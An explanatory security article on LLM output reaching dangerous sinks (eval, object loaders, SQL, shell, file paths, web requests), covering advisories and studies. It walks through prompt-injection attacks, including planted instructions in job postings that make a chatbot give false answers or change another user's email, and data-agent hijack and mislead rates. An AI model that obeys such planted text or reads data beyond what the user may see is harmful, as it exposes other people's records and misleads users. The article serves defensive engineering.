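PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents, published an example server whose calculator tool passed its string argument, `expression`, to `eval` without any restriction. The server used A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for sending requests between agents. It required no login and accepted connections on every network interface of the machine.

The full advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478* (2026), describes a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tester sent the example server a request without credentials, the model called the calculator, and `eval` ran the tester's code, which wrote a harmless marker file. One successful test doesn't show how often the attack would work, and a more cautious model might have declined the request, but the server did not limit the number of attempts.

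The advisory states that not every A2A deployment allows remote code execution, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-47391* (2026) repeats this. The finding covers only the example and deployments that combine open access with a similarly unsafe tool. NVD's *CVE-2026-47391 Detail* gives the same scope and the same fixed version, 4.6.40.

According to the advisory, the project is responsible for the flaw in its example even when someone runs it on a public network, because the project wrote the code for users to run and chose the tool, the network setting and the lack of a login. Open WebUI's defence of its Python tools does not apply here, since a person who asks a calculator for a sum is not submitting a program.

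PraisonAI also keeps a list of tools that it treats as dangerous by default, and `calculate` was not on it. The list has the same weakness as a blocklist of Python names, because a tool's name does not show what its code can do. The advisory recommends judging custom tools by their capabilities. It also recommends that the example replace `eval` with an arithmetic parser, listen only on the local machine by default, and refuse to start on a public interface without authentication. Finally, it proposes automated tests that search the official examples for evaluators and shell commands.

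### Objects rebuilt from stored text

Model output can also control a program without an evaluator. Programs hold data in objects, such as a chat message with its author and text, or a model connection with its address and key. Objects exist only in a running program's memory, so to save a conversation or pass it to another process, a framework must first serialise it, or write it out as text. To deserialise it, the framework reads the text, identifies the class (type of object) it describes, and calls that class's constructor, the code that sets up a new object.

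LangChain's `dumps` function serialises objects to JSON, and `loads` rebuilds them. Because the JSON may also hold plain data, LangChain uses a reserved key to mark the parts that describe objects. In CVE-2025-68664, `dumps` did not escape plain data that contained this key, so `loads` treated that data as an object LangChain had saved.

GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), a copy of LangChain's advisory, describes how model output can reach the object loader. Besides the answer, a model's response has fields for additional arguments and metadata, and prompt injection can influence their contents. Some of LangChain's streaming functions, which pass results along as they arrive, serialised the response and then deserialised it internally. The advisory names this as the most common route of attack. A developer could therefore be exposed without ever calling `loads` or saving anything to disk.

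With the old default settings, an attacker could use this to read secrets from environment variables, where applications often keep passwords and the keys to paid services. The attacker could also create objects with arguments they chose, but only from classes in LangChain's own trusted packages. Some of those classes contact the network or open files when their constructor runs.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* describes the result as arbitrary code execution, which the project's advisory does not claim. The advisory's severity score assumes a large loss of confidentiality but only a small effect on data integrity. The advisory also warns that Jinja2 templates, a text format LangChain supports for prompts, can run Python code, which may be what Red Hat had in mind. The better-supported description is theft of secrets and creation of unwanted objects.

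LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. `dumps` now puts a second marker around any plain data that contains the reserved key, and on loading, LangChain removes the marker and returns the contents as plain data. LangChain documents the same escaping for its JavaScript library. The Python release also changed the defaults for `loads`, which now accepts only classes on an allowlist, no longer reads secrets from environment variables, and refuses Jinja2 templates. These changes broke some existing applications, but they limit the damage if someone finds another gap in the escaping.

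### Loading more than the task needs

Such a gap appeared within five months. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-44843, includes a fault in the check on secret markers that let crafted data bypass the new escaping. The advisory is mainly about several older parts of LangChain that called the loader with the allowlist setting `"all"`, which permits every class LangChain can rebuild, although those parts needed only a few.

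An attacker can exploit this flaw through structured data in a user or network request, without steering a model. An application is exposed only if it accepts such data, passes it to LangChain without reducing it to a fixed form, keeps the attacker's nested structure in its run records, and uses one of the affected functions. The many applications that accept only a plain text message are therefore not exposed.

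If all four conditions hold, the attacker may be able to plant forged messages in a saved conversation, including messages that appear to come from the assistant or from the developer's system prompt. If the application later passes that history to the model, the forged messages act as a prompt injection on every subsequent turn. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 contain the fix. LangChain also deprecated three affected functions that the December advisory had already listed as vulnerable.

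LangChain also changed its advice about its default allowlist. An earlier version of its *load* reference page described the list as safe for simple types such as messages and documents. The later version labels the same default unsafe for data from untrusted sources and recommends allowing only chat-message classes or an explicit list chosen by the developer. A comment in the page's sample code still marks the default as "recommended", which may mislead developers who copy the sample without reading the warnings.

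The reason for the change is that an allowlist of classes does not restrict the arguments passed to them. A connection to a model is a legitimate object, but its arguments include the address it sends requests to, and an attacker who sets that address receives whatever the application sends. LangChain considers this expected behaviour because the loader is meant to restore a configuration faithfully, and LangChain tells developers to treat stored objects as "executable configuration".

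An application seldom needs a general object loader to restore a chat history. It can store each message as a role and a text, check that the role is permitted and the text is a string when it reads them back, and create the message objects in its own code. The stored data then determines only each message's role and text. The application should assign the role itself when it first saves a message, because a check on reading cannot distinguish a genuine system message from a forged one.

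## Model output passed to databases

SQL, the language used to query most databases, can do less than Python, so sending model output to a database is usually safer than sending it to a code evaluator. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) makes this argument and adds that databases have built-in access controls. But those controls protect a customer only if the developer uses them to limit access to what the person asking is allowed to see. Many agents instead connect through one account that can read everyone's records.

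### From question to rows

Text-to-SQL turns a question in ordinary language into an SQL statement. Suppose the hotel company adds an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bookings, and a customer named Ana asks how much she has spent.

1. The wrapper builds a prompt from Ana's question, her customer name and a description of the tables and their columns.
2. The model returns a statement: `SELECT SUM(price) FROM bookings WHERE customer = 'ana'`.
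3. The wrapper sends the statement to the database through the application's account, so it runs with that account's permissions.
4. The wrapper adds the resulting rows to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

In 2023, LangChain's SQL chain ran one model-written SQL statement per question. Its prompt had labelled fields for the question, query, result and answer. LangChain stopped the model when it began the result field, because otherwise the model would have made up the rows. LangChain's SQL agent could run several statements per question, using the results of each to choose the next.

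An attacker can enter at step 1 as the customer, or at step 4 through text stored earlier in the database, such as a hotel review. Stored text can affect only the answer in a chain, but in an agent it can also shape the next database statement.

### Two customers in one table

Ana shares the bookings table with another customer, Ben.

| booking | customer | hotel | price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | ana | Hotel Rivoli | 240 |
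| 102 | ana | Casa Verde | 180 |
| 103 | ben | Hotel Rivoli | 310 |

The statement in step 2 returns 420, the sum of Ana's two bookings. If the model leaves out the `WHERE` condition, the statement returns 730, and Ana can work out what Ben paid. A statement that selects every column without a condition returns Ben's whole booking. The model might write either of these unrestricted statements because Ana persuaded it to or by mistake.

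The usual protection against SQL injection is a parameterised query. The developer writes `SELECT SUM(price) FROM bookings WHERE customer = ?` and the program supplies the value "ana" separately, which is called binding. No value can remove the condition, because the developer fixed it in advance. In text-to-SQL, however, the model writes the condition. The wrapper could prompt the model to include a `?` and then bind Ana's name to it, but the model's output would still determine whether the `?` appears and what the rest of the statement does.

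The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists parameterised queries, read-only execution and output validation among its countermeasures to SQL injection in text-to-SQL systems. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider parameterisation necessary wherever a user's value enters a query, but insufficient once the model generates the query's structure.

A read-only account stops the model from deleting or changing bookings, but it doesn't protect Ben's privacy. The statement without a condition only reads a table the account is allowed to read, and the database cannot identify Ana as the user asking.

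A fixed query does not ensure that the user is authorized to see the rows it returns. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly reported case in which a shop's chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a lookup function. The function did not check that the order belonged to the person asking, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details.

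### Rules in the prompt

The simplest defense is to tell the model to return only the current customer's rows. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues tested such rules in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2025), the first systematic study of what they call prompt-to-SQL injection, in which an attacker's text causes a model to write harmful SQL. For their experiments, run in 2023, they built a job-listings website with a LangChain chatbot powered by GPT-3.5, and gave its database account full permissions so that the model was the only safeguard. They tried seven attacks, 30 times each, against both LangChain's SQL chain and its SQL agent where possible.

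Three attacks used LangChain's default prompt, which placed no restrictions on the SQL. The attacker asked the chatbot to delete a table, change a record or print a table's contents, and it did so every time. The researchers then added prompt rules against changing data and against reading other users' data. The rules stopped the simplest requests, but for each rule the researchers found wording that bypassed it in every trial.

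The last two attacks placed instructions in a job posting, where the chatbot would find them while answering someone else's question. One made the chatbot give a false answer, and succeeded in every trial with the chain and in 60% with the agent. The other worked only on the agent, where it succeeded in every trial. It changed another user's email address, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then had the agent answer the original question normally.

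Pedro and colleagues repeated the four attacks on restricted prompts with six other models. GPT-4 was the most robust. It required more elaborate prompts, and they could not reproduce the email attack on it. Simpler wording worked on most of the others.

These models are now old. In 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models without success, but they did not try to improve the prompts. Their main experiment was on misdirected web requests rather than SQL. In it, they also tested whether prompt rules could keep a concert-ticket assistant away from internal pages, running each scenario ten times per model.

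Without prompt rules, all four kinds of direct attack succeeded in every trial on Llama 3.3 70B, and none succeeded on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Rules listing the permitted addresses blocked every direct attack on all seven models. When instructions were planted in a concert review, successful attacks with the rules in place fell from five to zero on GPT-oss 120B but rose from six to ten on Llama. The planted text in the test with rules also claimed that the rules had changed, so the increase on Llama may be due to a stronger attack rather than to the rules.

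Prompt rules can also fail without an attacker. In *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, Fei and Yang (2026) added job roles and permissions to three standard collections of database questions, producing 21,502 test cases over 53 databases, and put each role's permissions in the prompt. Many systems that scored well with unrestricted access often wrote SQL statements that the role did not permit. Sometimes a model applied the permissions correctly in its reasoning but violated them in the final SQL. Extra training and worked examples helped only a little. Fei and Yang conclude that the database should still enforce the permissions, even if the model has learned them.

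### Four defences and their costs

Pedro and colleagues also built four defences and tested them on an online bookshop with about two million reviews.

| Defence | How it works | What it stopped | Added time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted database role | The chatbot gets its own connection, which can only read | Every attack that changed data | Negligible | Cannot separate customers who share a table |
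| Query rewriting | A parser narrows each protected table to the current user's rows | Reading other users' data | 1.87 ms on average | The parser must find every use of the table |
| Preloading | The application puts the user's own data in the prompt in advance | Reading other users' data | 0.7 ms on average | Large amounts of data raise cost and delay |
| Second model as guard | Another model checks query results for planted instructions | Both attacks through job postings | About 0.4 s | An attacker may fool the guard as well |

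The four defences together stopped all seven attacks. The guard was by far the slowest, adding between 8% and 20% to the response time, and it was the only one that stopped the false answers.

For Ana's question, query rewriting would turn a statement with no condition into this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(price) FROM (
  SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE customer = 'ana'
) AS own_bookings
```

The inner query runs first and leaves only Ana's rows, so the answer is 420 even though the model omitted the condition, whether by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it. The weak point is the parser, which the application's developer has to write and maintain. SQL offers many ways to refer to a table, and a parser that missed one would expose the table.

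### Row-level rules tied to the user

A database can apply the same restriction itself. Pedro and colleagues describe database permissions as working only on whole tables, but PostgreSQL, the database they used, also supports rules for individual rows. If each customer has a database login that matches the `customer` column, the developer can write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

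CREATE POLICY own_bookings ON bookings
  FOR SELECT
  USING (customer = current_user);
```

When Ana signs in, the application opens a connection under her login, and the database hides other users' rows. `SELECT SUM(price) FROM bookings` now returns 420, and a request for the whole table returns only her two bookings. The model can write any query, but the query runs only on Ana's data, regardless of the prompt's wording.

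This protection requires the identity to come from the sign-in, never from the model's output. A site with many customers may prefer one shared database account and a session setting that records the current customer's name. That is weaker, because the model's SQL statement runs in the same session and may be able to change the setting. The developer also has to check which account the assistant uses, since PostgreSQL by default exempts a table's owner from its row-level rules, and many applications connect as the owner. The rule covers only the table it names, so a copy of the bookings made for monthly reports needs its own rule.

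Enforcement in the database can also make an assistant less useful. Fei and Yang point out that the database may reject a statement only after the model has written it, which leaves the user without an answer even when a permitted query would have worked. Row-level rules can cause errors that are harder to notice. If Ana asks for the average price that all customers pay, the database averages only her own two bookings, and the model may present the result as the average for all customers.

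### Langroid's SQL agent

Langroid, whose table agent ran model output through Python's `eval`, also has an agent for SQL databases. NVD's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) reports that before version 0.63.0 this agent ran whatever SQL the model wrote. Some database accounts can start programs on the database server or read and write its files. If a developer connected the agent through such an account, anyone who could influence the agent's input, including through text in the query results, could run code on the server. MITRE's *Langroid has Prompt to SQL Injection, Leading to RCE* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. An account limited to reading the tables the agent needed would have prevented the code execution, even on the old version.

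Version 0.63.0 parses each statement and by default accepts only `SELECT`. It then checks the statement against a blocklist of dangerous patterns for that type of database. Developers who trust everyone who can influence the agent can restore the old behaviour with a setting.

The allowlist of statement types was a sound change, but a `SELECT` can call functions, and the blocklist did not cover all the dangerous ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-50180* (2026), published less than six weeks after the first entry, reports that some `SELECT` statements still passed both checks. One of the missing functions could read files on the server. Version 0.64.0 extended the blocklist, but NVD then recorded that the new pattern missed some forms of the same function call, which version 0.65.1 corrected. The pattern was matched against the statement's text, but Langroid was already parsing the statement, and a check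 on the parsed version could identify the function however the model had written the call. An allowlist of functions would also reject dangerous functions missing from the blocklist.

Even the corrected checks would let Ana read Ben's booking, since that takes only a plain `SELECT` with no dangerous function.

### Eight weaknesses in data agents

A data agent does more than answer single questions. It plans an analysis, queries databases, runs Python, reads files and writes a report. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, identify eight weaknesses in such systems:

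1. **Conflicting sources.** The agent has no rule for which source to believe when two disagree.
2. **Unverified content.** It uses text from tables and files without checking where the text came from.
3. **Costly queries.** It runs a query without first checking how much work the query will take.
4. **Differences between languages.** Dividing 37 by 1,000 can give 0 in SQL and 0.037 in Python, and the agent may keep trying to reconcile the two.
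5. **Endless chains.** It may run cheap queries one after another with no stopping point.
6. **Forgotten rules.** Security instructions lose their effect as a long session fills the prompt.
7. **Shared accounts.** The agent's database account can read more than the user is allowed to see, as in Ana's case.
8. **Combined answers.** Permitted queries can reveal a secret together. If a region has only one taxpayer, the national tax total minus the total for all other regions is that person's tax.

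The researchers turned these weaknesses into 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 attacks for each. They ran the attacks on four open-source agents and two commercial services, then repeated them on one agent with three other models, for 3,075 tests in total. Every agent could be exploited through at least five of the eight weaknesses.

The attacks are grouped by goal. A hijack succeeded if it caused any unauthorised effect, even within a single response. An attempt to mislead succeeded if the agent's figure came within 10% of the one the attacker wanted. An attempt to drain resources succeeded if the agent used more than five times the tokens or time of a harmless request. The rates below are averages over the techniques for each goal.

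| System | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 1% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery | 14% | 60% | 9% |

DataInterpreter's low rates reflect its frequent failures to connect to the database, which left many attacks with nothing to work on, rather than good security. Hijacks still reached the host machine or network in 9.3% of all attempts, more than on any other open-source agent. DB-GPT had the highest hijack rate, but it ran code in a sandbox, and no attack escaped. The commercial figures are less comparable with the rest because those services did not expose the execution records and token counts that the researchers used for the open-source agents.

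Databricks blocked 149 of 150 hijack attempts, often citing the policy it was following, but it accepted misleading evidence more than half the time. Access controls do little against misleading evidence planted in the data, because the user is allowed to read that data and the agent to use it.

Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2, DB-GPT's original model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash cut the hijack rate from 41% to between 21% and 23%, and the drain rate from 34% to 11% or less. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model redistributes risk rather than removing it, which is true but understates the improvement. Still, three techniques succeeded more often with at least one of the new models. The largest rise was for attacks that planted SQL in a table, which succeeded 24% of the time with DeepSeek, 44% with Sonnet and 48% with GPT-5.2. With 25 attacks per technique, that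 is a rise from 6 successes to 11 or 12. This is too few to rank the models, but enough to show that database permissions are still necessary with a stronger model.

### Costly queries and misleading answers

Row-level rules limit what a query can read but not how long it can run. In one test, LAMBDA ran a query that paired every row of one table with every row of another. Each table had 13.8 million rows, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA had no way to cancel a running query, so it stopped responding for 30 minutes. A time limit set in the database would have ended the query, and a cap on the number of queries per question would stop endless chains of queries. Both limits will also cut off some legitimate analyses, so developers have to set them according to the work they expect.

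Misleading answers are harder to prevent. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attacker plants a file with an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5. An agent that follows it can run a correct, permitted query and still report the wrong total.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes one solution, in which the model writes the query and the analysis code without seeing the data that comes back. Text planted in the database then cannot influence the model, although the results and charts can still leak information. The agent also cannot change its approach based on the results.

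Developers can also restrict an agent to queries written in advance, but *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that they would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This seriously limits a data agent but matters less for the hotel's assistant, since most customers ask about the same few things. The developer can write a query for each, let the model choose one and fill in the dates, and have the wrapper bind the customer's name from the sign-in.

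## Model output used in shell commands, file paths and web requests

Security engineers call shell commands, file access and web requests sinks, meaning sensitive operations that untrusted data can reach. A parameterised query stops a value from changing the structure of an SQL statement, and passing arguments as a separate list does much the same for a command. File paths and web addresses need a different fix, because a path that doesn't count as injection under either definition can still lead to the wrong file.

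### One string or a list of arguments

Suppose the hotel company keeps its reviews in a text file, and the agent has a tool that searches the file with `grep`, a standard program that prints every line containing a given piece of text. The wrapper can start `grep` in two ways:

```python
# One string, interpreted by a shell
subprocess.run(f"grep {name} reviews.txt", shell=True)

# A program name and separate arguments, with no shell
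subprocess.run(["grep", name, "reviews.txt"])
```

A shell interprets typed commands. It splits each line at the spaces, acts on special characters, and starts the named programs. If an application inserts the model's output "Hotel Rivoli" unquoted into a `grep` command, the shell treats it as two words, and `grep` searches for "Hotel" in a file called "Rivoli". "L'Aquila" causes an error because its apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes. Other characters can attach another command to the line, so an attacker who controls the name can run anything the application's account is allowed to run.

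Both names work when passed in a list of arguments. The Python documentation explains that its library never starts a shell unless the developer asks for one, so every character can safely reach the program. If the developer does ask for a shell, the application has to quote each value correctly. Windows is an exception because it may run a batch file (a file of stored commands) through a shell even if the developer didn't ask for one. For batch files with untrusted arguments, the documentation suggests requesting the shell explicitly so that Python escapes the special characters.

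### What an argument list leaves open

The program that receives the arguments still interprets them, and most command-line programs treat a value that starts with a hyphen as an option, which changes what the program does. MITRE's *CWE-88* calls this argument injection. In its main example, a developer accepts only file names made of letters, digits and hyphens. A name that begins with a hyphen passes the check, but the program reads it as an option.

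MITRE's suggested fixes are to require the value to start with a letter or digit, to put `--` before it, or to do the work without an outside program. Many programs treat `--` as the end of the options. The hotel tool could do without `grep`, since Python can search a text file in a few lines.

According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026), versions of Anthropic's `mcp-server-git` before 2025.12.18 passed arguments straight to Git's command line, where a value that looked like an option could cause Git to overwrite files. `mcp-server-git` is an MCP server for working with the version-control program Git. The repaired server rejects values that start with a hyphen, then confirms that the value refers to something that exists in the repository. The second check is the stronger protection because it tests whether the value is what it should be.

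Passing arguments as a list also doesn't limit which program runs or what it does. Some programs run one of their arguments as code, and if the model chooses the program, it can run arbitrary commands. The developer should therefore fix the program's name in the wrapper and avoid programs that interpret code.

### MS-Agent's command filter

MS-Agent, a framework from ModelScope, has a shell tool that accepts whole commands from the model. A filter compared each command with a blocklist of text patterns before the shell ran it. CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), published on 2 March, reports that attackers could bypass the filter and run commands with the permissions of the MS-Agent process. The Center had notified ModelScope on 15 January but received neither a statement nor a patch. GCVE (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-2256,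 affecting versions up to 1.6.0rc1.

A blocklist of shell commands is incomplete for the same reasons as a blocklist of Python names. The shell also transforms a command before running it, so the command that runs may differ from the text the filter approved. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security firm Adversa AI found string-matching command filters unsound in 10 of the 11 open-source agents it surveyed.

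For MS-Agent, the CERT Coordination Center recommends strict allowlists, a sandbox, and least privilege (giving a component only the permissions its task needs). It also advises using MS-Agent only where the content it reads is trusted, validated or sanitised. Few users can meet that condition, because the advisory's examples of exposed tasks are analysing code and summarising documents, and people often give an agent those tasks because they have not read the material.

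### CARE, a checker that parses commands

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that examines the structure of each shell command before it runs. It works in three stages:

1. It converts the command to a standard form by removing outer wrappers, normalising quotation marks and decoding simple disguises. It runs nothing while doing so.
2. It parses the result and gives it four scores between 0 and 1. These cover the kind of operation, the paths involved, any match with 139 known risky patterns, and suspicious structure.
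3. It combines the scores and allows, blocks or further examines the command.

The combined score is

0.3 × operation + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure.

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those values, it blocks the command immediately if one piece of evidence is strong enough, such as an attempt to write to a protected path. Otherwise, it passes the command to a language model instructed to block when unsure. In one of the paper's examples, a command that would have given an attacker lasting access scored 0.60 for its operation and 0 for everything else. Its overall score was 0.18, so CARE passed it to the language model, which blocked it.

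Path risk scores differ for reading and writing. Reading a file that describes the operating system counts as low risk. Writing to a system settings file counts as high risk, as does any access to a file that holds secrets.

The main test had 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. CARE detected 167 of the dangerous commands and blocked three of the safe ones, taking 2.3 milliseconds per command on average. The table compares CARE with some of the alternatives that Liu and colleagues tested.

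| Checker | Dangerous commands detected | False alarms, main test | False alarms, outside tests | Attack commands that still ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 17.3% | 0% | 0–2% | 72.7% |
| Language model alone | 67.3% | 11.3% | 22–25% | 51.3% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 82.3% | 45.9% | 57–63% | 26.3% |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% | 9–16% | 37.3% |
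| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% | 8–13% | 52.5% |

CARE's detection rate varied across three outside collections of commands. Its published scores imply that it detected 222 of 250 disguised commands, a larger share than on the main test, but only 41 of 69 commands that misuse ordinary system programs and 66 of 123 from a public archive of exploits. It raised more false alarms on all three collections than on the main test. These tests included some safe commands chosen because they look dangerous, so ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms.

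For the last column, a language model wrote 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and the researchers ran them in a sandbox. With no checker, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. CARE's fixed rules cut this to 37.3%, but adding the language model as a judge raised it to 52.5%, or 91 more commands. The same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote and judged the attacks, which may explain part of the increase. On the main test, consulting the model kept only three harmless commands from being blocked. A developer who expects hostile output would do better with the fixed rules alone.

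Liu and colleagues also apply the main-test rates to a case where 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24, and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. At the false-alarm rates from the outside tests, it would block roughly 800 to 1,300 harmless commands.

CARE judges each command separately, without seeing the user's request or the earlier commands, so it can miss an attack spread over several steps. Liu and colleagues say that it only partly reduces risk and that a sandbox is still needed. When an agent needs only a few operations, separate tools that each run a fixed program are safer than a shell tool with a checker.

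### Resolving a path before checking it

Suppose the hotel assistant saves booking confirmations in the folder `/srv/hotel/exports`, and the model supplies the file names. The wrapper joins the folder and the name to make a path. But a path can include `..`, which means the parent folder, and a symbolic link can redirect one location to another. A path that starts with the permitted folder can therefore lead outside it, which is called path traversal.

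The standard repair resolves the path to its real location and then checks that location:

```python
from pathlib import Path

ROOT = Path("/srv/hotel/exports").resolve()

def export_path(name):
    path = (ROOT / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(ROOT):
        raise ValueError("outside the exports folder")
    return path
```

Here `resolve()` follows any links and resolves parent-folder steps (`..`). The comparison uses whole folder names, so it rejects `/srv/hotel/exports-old`, which a comparison of only the opening characters would accept. MITRE's general rule is likewise to decode input and convert it to standard form before validating it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can introduce something dangerous after the check. The wrapper must then open the path the function returns, not the text the model supplied.

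The check keeps files inside the folder but does not stop Ana's confirmation from overwriting Ben's. It can also fail if someone changes a link after the check but before the write. The model doesn't need to supply a file name for this task, because the wrapper can confirm that the booking belongs to the signed-in customer and build the name from the booking number.

Anthropic's Git server also lacked a path check. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the server's tool for creating repositories accepted any path on the machine until version 2025.9.25. Automated searches such as VIPER-MCP look for faults of this kind in MCP servers.

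### Semantic Kernel's file-transfer function

Semantic Kernel can run model-written Python in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. Code in the sandbox cannot reach the host, the machine that runs the agent. The framework moves files between the two with upload and download functions that run on the host.

Developers of the .NET edition mistakenly marked the download helper function as a tool by leaving the `[KernelFunction]` attribute on it. The resulting flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let the model save a file anywhere on the host.

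The sandbox correctly confined the code inside it, but the download function ran outside with the agent's own permissions, so hostile model output could cause it to copy a file from the sandbox to the host. Writing a file anywhere on the host can lead to remote code execution, because operating systems automatically start programs in certain folders. In both the .NET and Python editions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so a prompt injection could copy passwords or keys into the sandbox.

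*CVE-2026-25592* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, classifies the flaw as path traversal and scores it 9.9 out of 10. The missing path check fits that class, but the more basic mistake was exposing the function to the model at all. Microsoft notes that removing the attribute that exposed it was enough to break the attack. The fix also resolves the path and checks it against an allowlist of folders, which protects developers who call the function from their own code. Uploads gained similar protection, but developers have to switch it on.

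OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 1.71.0 for .NET and 1.39.3 for Python. Developers who cannot upgrade can add a filter that checks the path before each call. Since a single misplaced attribute can expose a function, a framework's automated tests should compare the tools offered to the model with a human-approved list.

### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chooses. The hotel agent would be at risk if it looked up parking details on each hotel's website, because the hotel's owner supplies the address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built this flaw into their test application.

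The attacker benefits because a server can often reach internal pages and databases that refuse connections from outside. Many cloud machines can also reach a metadata service, an internal address that supplies information about the machine and sometimes credentials.

If a tool needs only a few websites, the wrapper can keep an allowlist of their names. If the agent browses widely, the wrapper must instead look up the IP address behind each website's name, refuse the request if that address is internal, and otherwise connect to the same address it checked. It repeats the check each time a website redirects the request. A firewall between the tool and the internal network still protects that network if the wrapper's check has a mistake.

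### CrewAI's four flaws

On 30 March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center published *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (VU#221883). It reports that CrewAI's document search tools did not properly validate web addresses (CVE-2026-2286) and that the JSON file loader did not check paths (CVE-2026-2285).

The other two flaws concerned CrewAI's code interpreter, which normally ran Python in an isolated Docker container. If Docker was unavailable, the interpreter switched to a weaker sandbox that code could escape. CrewAI had documented the switch but acknowledged that users might expect Docker's isolation throughout. A safer design would fail closed, refusing to run code when Docker is unavailable.

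CrewAI first planned to add the missing modules to a blocklist and to consider a fail-closed setting. By 20 May it had removed the interpreter and was directing users to external sandboxes. It had also written one function to check paths and another to check web addresses, and applied them in more than 20 tools. A shared check is easier to maintain than 20 separate ones, but a mistake in it affects every tool that uses it.

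CrewAI's check on web addresses had a mistake. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package* (2026) lists versions before 1.14.0 as vulnerable to the original flaw. VulnCheck's *CrewAI < 1.15.1 SSRF Filter Bypass via HTTP Redirect in Scrape Tools* reports a second flaw, which Rapid7 lists as CVE-2026-62240. The function looked up the web address once, compared the result with a blocklist, and returned the original web address, so a tool could contact a different destination from the one CrewAI had checked. The path function for the hotel's exports avoids the equivalent mistake by returning the resolved location for the wrapper to use.

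### AutoGen Studio and local services

Developers often run services on their own computers and restrict them to connections from the same machine. They may leave out a login because they assume no outsider can connect. A browsing agent undermines that assumption because it opens outsiders' web pages on that machine.

In June 2026, Microsoft described such a case in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework. If an agent opened a malicious page on the machine where AutoGen Studio was running, the page's own script could contact the program's MCP connection and start a command under the developer's account. The attack combined three weaknesses:

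- **Local origin.** The connection accepted requests only from the local machine. Microsoft found that this did not keep out a page open in the agent's browser.
- **Missing login check.** The general login code skipped MCP requests because its authors expected the MCP code to check them. The MCP code did not, so turning on a login left the connection open.
- **Unrestricted command.** The MCP code took a command from the request and ran it, with no allowlist of programs.

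The model only had to open the page, as it would if a user asked for a summary. It did not have to write a command or call a dangerous tool, so a filter that inspects its tool calls would find an ordinary request to browse.

In the repaired code, the server stores the command in advance under a one-time identifier and rejects unknown identifiers. MCP requests also go through the normal login check. Microsoft advises developers to require a login even for local services, to allowlist the programs that can start as MCP servers, and to run browsing agents under a separate user account or in a container or virtual machine.

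The Hacker News (2026) found the vulnerable code in 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, two pre-release packages on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Microsoft's statement that the affected component was never in a packaged release on PyPI is true of the stable release, 0.4.2.2, but not of these two. Python's installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so an ordinary installation did not include the flaw. Anyone who had installed a pre-release had to get the repaired code from the project's repository, because PyPI did not yet have a fixed package. Microsoft reported no attacks outside its own research.

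## Why tests with well-behaved output miss these failures

Frameworks with published injection flaws often have large test suites. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 588 test functions in CrewAI, 1,041 in AutoGen and 241 in PraisonAI as of mid-2025. Most tests of this kind check that the framework correctly handles a reasonable model reply. A wrapper with an injection flaw usually handles such a reply correctly, so it passes.

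### What developers usually test

Hasan and colleagues hand-classified 377 test functions sampled from 39 frameworks and 382 from 439 applications built on them. About 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests dealt with tools and supporting code such as parsers. Only about 5% dealt with the model and about 1% with prompts. This focus is sensible because ordinary code gives the same result every time and a model may not. So developers do test the code around the wrapper, and they miss injection flaws mainly because of the values they test it with.

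Suppose the hotel agent's developer wants to test the search tool without paying for a model call. The developer writes a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared reply, here a call to `search_hotels` with the city "Paris", and the test checks that Hotel Rivoli comes back. About 24% of the framework tests and 21% of the application tests used stand-ins for some component. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends mocking the model to make its behaviour reproducible.

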